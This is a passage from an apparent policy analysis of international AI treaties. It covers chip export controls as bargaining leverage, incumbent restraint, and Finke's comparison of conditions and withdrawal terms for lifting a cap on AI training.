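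Early access for defenders is unusual because diffusion makes it more valuable. By Anthropic's assessment, open-weight models with abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview appeared about five months after its announcement. A country that could use Mythos Preview in April had those months to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers could download a comparable tool. This head start would be worth much less if such tools never spread. Incumbents can therefore offer early access most persuasively when they expect the capability to spread soon. But the follower has to repair its systems before that happens, and has little reason to make concessions for access afterwards.

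### Chips and computing services

Anyone can copy model weights for almost nothing, but each chip has to be manufactured. Open-weight releases make chips more valuable, because a free model is useful only to someone who can run it. A follower that expects models to spread quickly should therefore want computing power more than one that expects no diffusion.

Several proposals use this scarcity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Countries could buy chips by accepting inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other incentives, including a proposal by Robert Trager and others to make market access conditional. An international organisation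 would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to keep their certificates. Access to a large market doesn't spread the way software does. The rule would be most powerful if both the United States and China adopted it.

The best-known version of the bargain, chips for safety, would have the United States ease its export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written as Trump arrived in Beijing in May, says Washington should reject this as it did in 2024. Singer argues the point only briefly, but the joining condition supplies a reason. A state that needs two years to obtain chips requires 45 to abstain for ten years, while a state that already has them and waits six and a half months requires 58. Delivering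 the chips thus raises the compensation the follower requires by 13, and it makes the follower's promise harder to keep if the chips are useful mainly for what it has promised not to do.

This argument is weaker if the agreement restricts training but allows people to run existing models, because the chips have plenty of permitted uses, though inspectors would have to check that the follower used them only for those purposes. It is weaker still if the incumbent keeps the chips and rents out computing power, since it can end the service after a violation. Washington moved away from this option with its November restrictions on rented chips. Renting also revives the fear of a kill switch, because the follower has to worry that the incumbent will cut off its access.

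Some proposals that Finke cites would give the signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' development by withholding its key. A follower could then own its chips while the incumbents kept control over how it used them, and it would have the same control over theirs. Finke does not assume that anyone will have built such a system in time.

Chips will stay a good inducement only while the follower cannot make them. Every improvement in China's factories reduces what the United States could get in return for relaxing export controls. American officials who want to save this inducement for a better deal later are betting that Chinese chipmaking will stay far behind.

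Singer proposes starting instead with talks on how to test models, with limits on what each side reveals. Singer's reason is that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks since the failed talks of 2024, with results that resembled Anthropic's, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. If both governments already believe in the danger, they may need few concessions in return for discussing it, but comparing tests is a much smaller step than giving up a capability.

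### Restraint by the incumbents

Incumbents can also offer to limit themselves. The fullest proposal is the MIRI draft, under which every party would stop work that brings superintelligence closer and would help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent such work in states outside the agreement.

Diffusion raises the value of this offer. A follower may never draw level while the leader keeps advancing, but if the leader stops, leaks help the follower catch up. In the invented numbers, being level is worth 40. If the agreement let a follower draw level after a year, it would get about 36 of that, and faster leaks would let it draw level sooner. For the same reason, the incumbent gives up more by making the offer when diffusion is fast. Incumbents can also make smaller promises, such as matched safety research, which lengthened cooperation in Gan's model.

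Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the strongest objection. They know of no clear case in which great powers refrained from developing a potent weapon without having a substitute for it. In their view, the only multilateral arrangement with a strong record for such technologies is nonproliferation combined with norms of use, in which the leading states keep the weapon and agree on how to use it. The treaties in Finke's survey do little to contradict them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles, but both kept the missiles, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships, including ones nobody had yet built, until Japan withdrew in the 1930s.

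Diplomacy in 2026 follows the same pattern. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on a norm for how AI is used in military decisions, but Trump refused to slow American development. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

A follower should therefore be sceptical when an incumbent offers restraint, and ask for that restraint at the start. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament and delivered little. A ceiling on training that binds incumbents from the first day, with inspectors in their data centres, would be much harder to postpone.

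### Finke's comparison of endings

Whatever the follower receives, it must also decide how long its own promise should last. Finke looked for precedents in eight treaties: the NPT, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, the naval and missile defence treaties, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. None specifies an achievement that would end the treaty. They mostly set out how a single state may leave before the treaty has reached its goal.

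Finke then judged seven conditions for relaxing a cap on training by four criteria. An accurate condition lifts the cap only when the danger has passed. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. The other two criteria are sovereignty, or how much freedom states keep to change their minds, and whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Finke gave the most weight to accuracy, followed by sovereignty.

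| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
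| Progress in safety research and social resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed date scores badly on accuracy because it arrives whether or not anyone has solved the problem. If developers used the last years to prepare for a race, as Finke fears, the parties might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The date would also give companies and other interested groups an obvious time to lobby.

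Finke's own recommendation is a five-year term during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. It borrows from the 1985 ozone convention, which mainly committed its members to research and left the binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI is advancing much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

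This design would give a follower considerable leverage in year five. The parties must agree on the new conditions, so a state that wanted more could hold out. In 1995, by contrast, a majority could make the NPT permanent even for states that would have preferred otherwise. Finke mentions a variation that would require agreement only from a chosen group of signatories. If that group consisted of the incumbents, followers would lose this leverage and should ask for more when they sign.

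Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

In Gan's model, the time a cheating follower would need to catch a paused leader fell from twelve months at the start to 5.7 after two years. Both are longer than the four-month notice period, so a state could leave legally in less time than it would take to catch up in secret. The short notice period protects signatories against outsiders but gives them little time to react to one another.

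### An end date tied to an event

An agreement could instead end when a measurable condition is met, such as a comparable capability becoming widely available. Under a supply restriction, such a condition only reflects diffusion that has already happened, as the American rule on foreign availability did.

Whether diffusion makes an abstention commitment worthless depends on whether the agreement delays diffusion. Suppose open-weight models will reach a fixed level of cyber capability in six and a half months whatever the follower does. If the follower's promise lapses at that point, the follower gives up almost nothing and the incumbent gains almost nothing, because the follower would not have had the capability sooner anyway. The follower would lose more from a slow procedure for declaring that open-weight models have reached that level than from the promise itself. With the usual numbers,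 it loses about 2 from a three-month delay and about 9 from a year's delay, compared with 58 from a fixed ten-year term. Letting the promise lapse this way makes the agreement easier for the follower to accept, but it shortens a ten-year commitment to about half a year.

The same clause is more useful if the follower's own companies would have published the model. By holding them back, the follower prevents the publication that would release it from its promise, and the clause assures it that it will not be the only state without the capability if somebody else publishes first. The clause is also more useful for capability levels that nobody has reached. In the earlier calculations from Gan's model, a follower needed 10 to 12 months to reach a level well above today's frontier if the leader kept going, and 22 to 41 months if the leader stopped. An agreement that also binds the incumbents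 can therefore delay publication, and so extend the follower's promise, by a year or more.

If an event ends the limits, developers have no certain date to prepare for, which removes part of Finke's worry about fixed terms. They could still prepare as they watched open-weight models approach the threshold, or bring the event about themselves. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work towards any condition that would lift the limits, whatever its purpose. A state that wanted to escape the limits could quietly help a developer abroad publish a strong enough model. People who wanted to keep the limits could cheat as well. Finke notes that if lifting them required a period without AI incidents, these people would be tempted to cause some.

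The parties could dispute the measurement. In October 2026, Anthropic's assessment and Epoch's cyber index gave conflicting results on whether open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview. If a treaty had released its followers once a model comparable to Mythos Preview was freely available, the parties could reasonably have argued that month either that the condition was met or that it wasn't. The choice of tests matters just as much, since open-weight models trail by several months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Negotiators would have to agree on the tests, the passing score and who runs the tests before signing, while neither side could be sure which choice would favour it.
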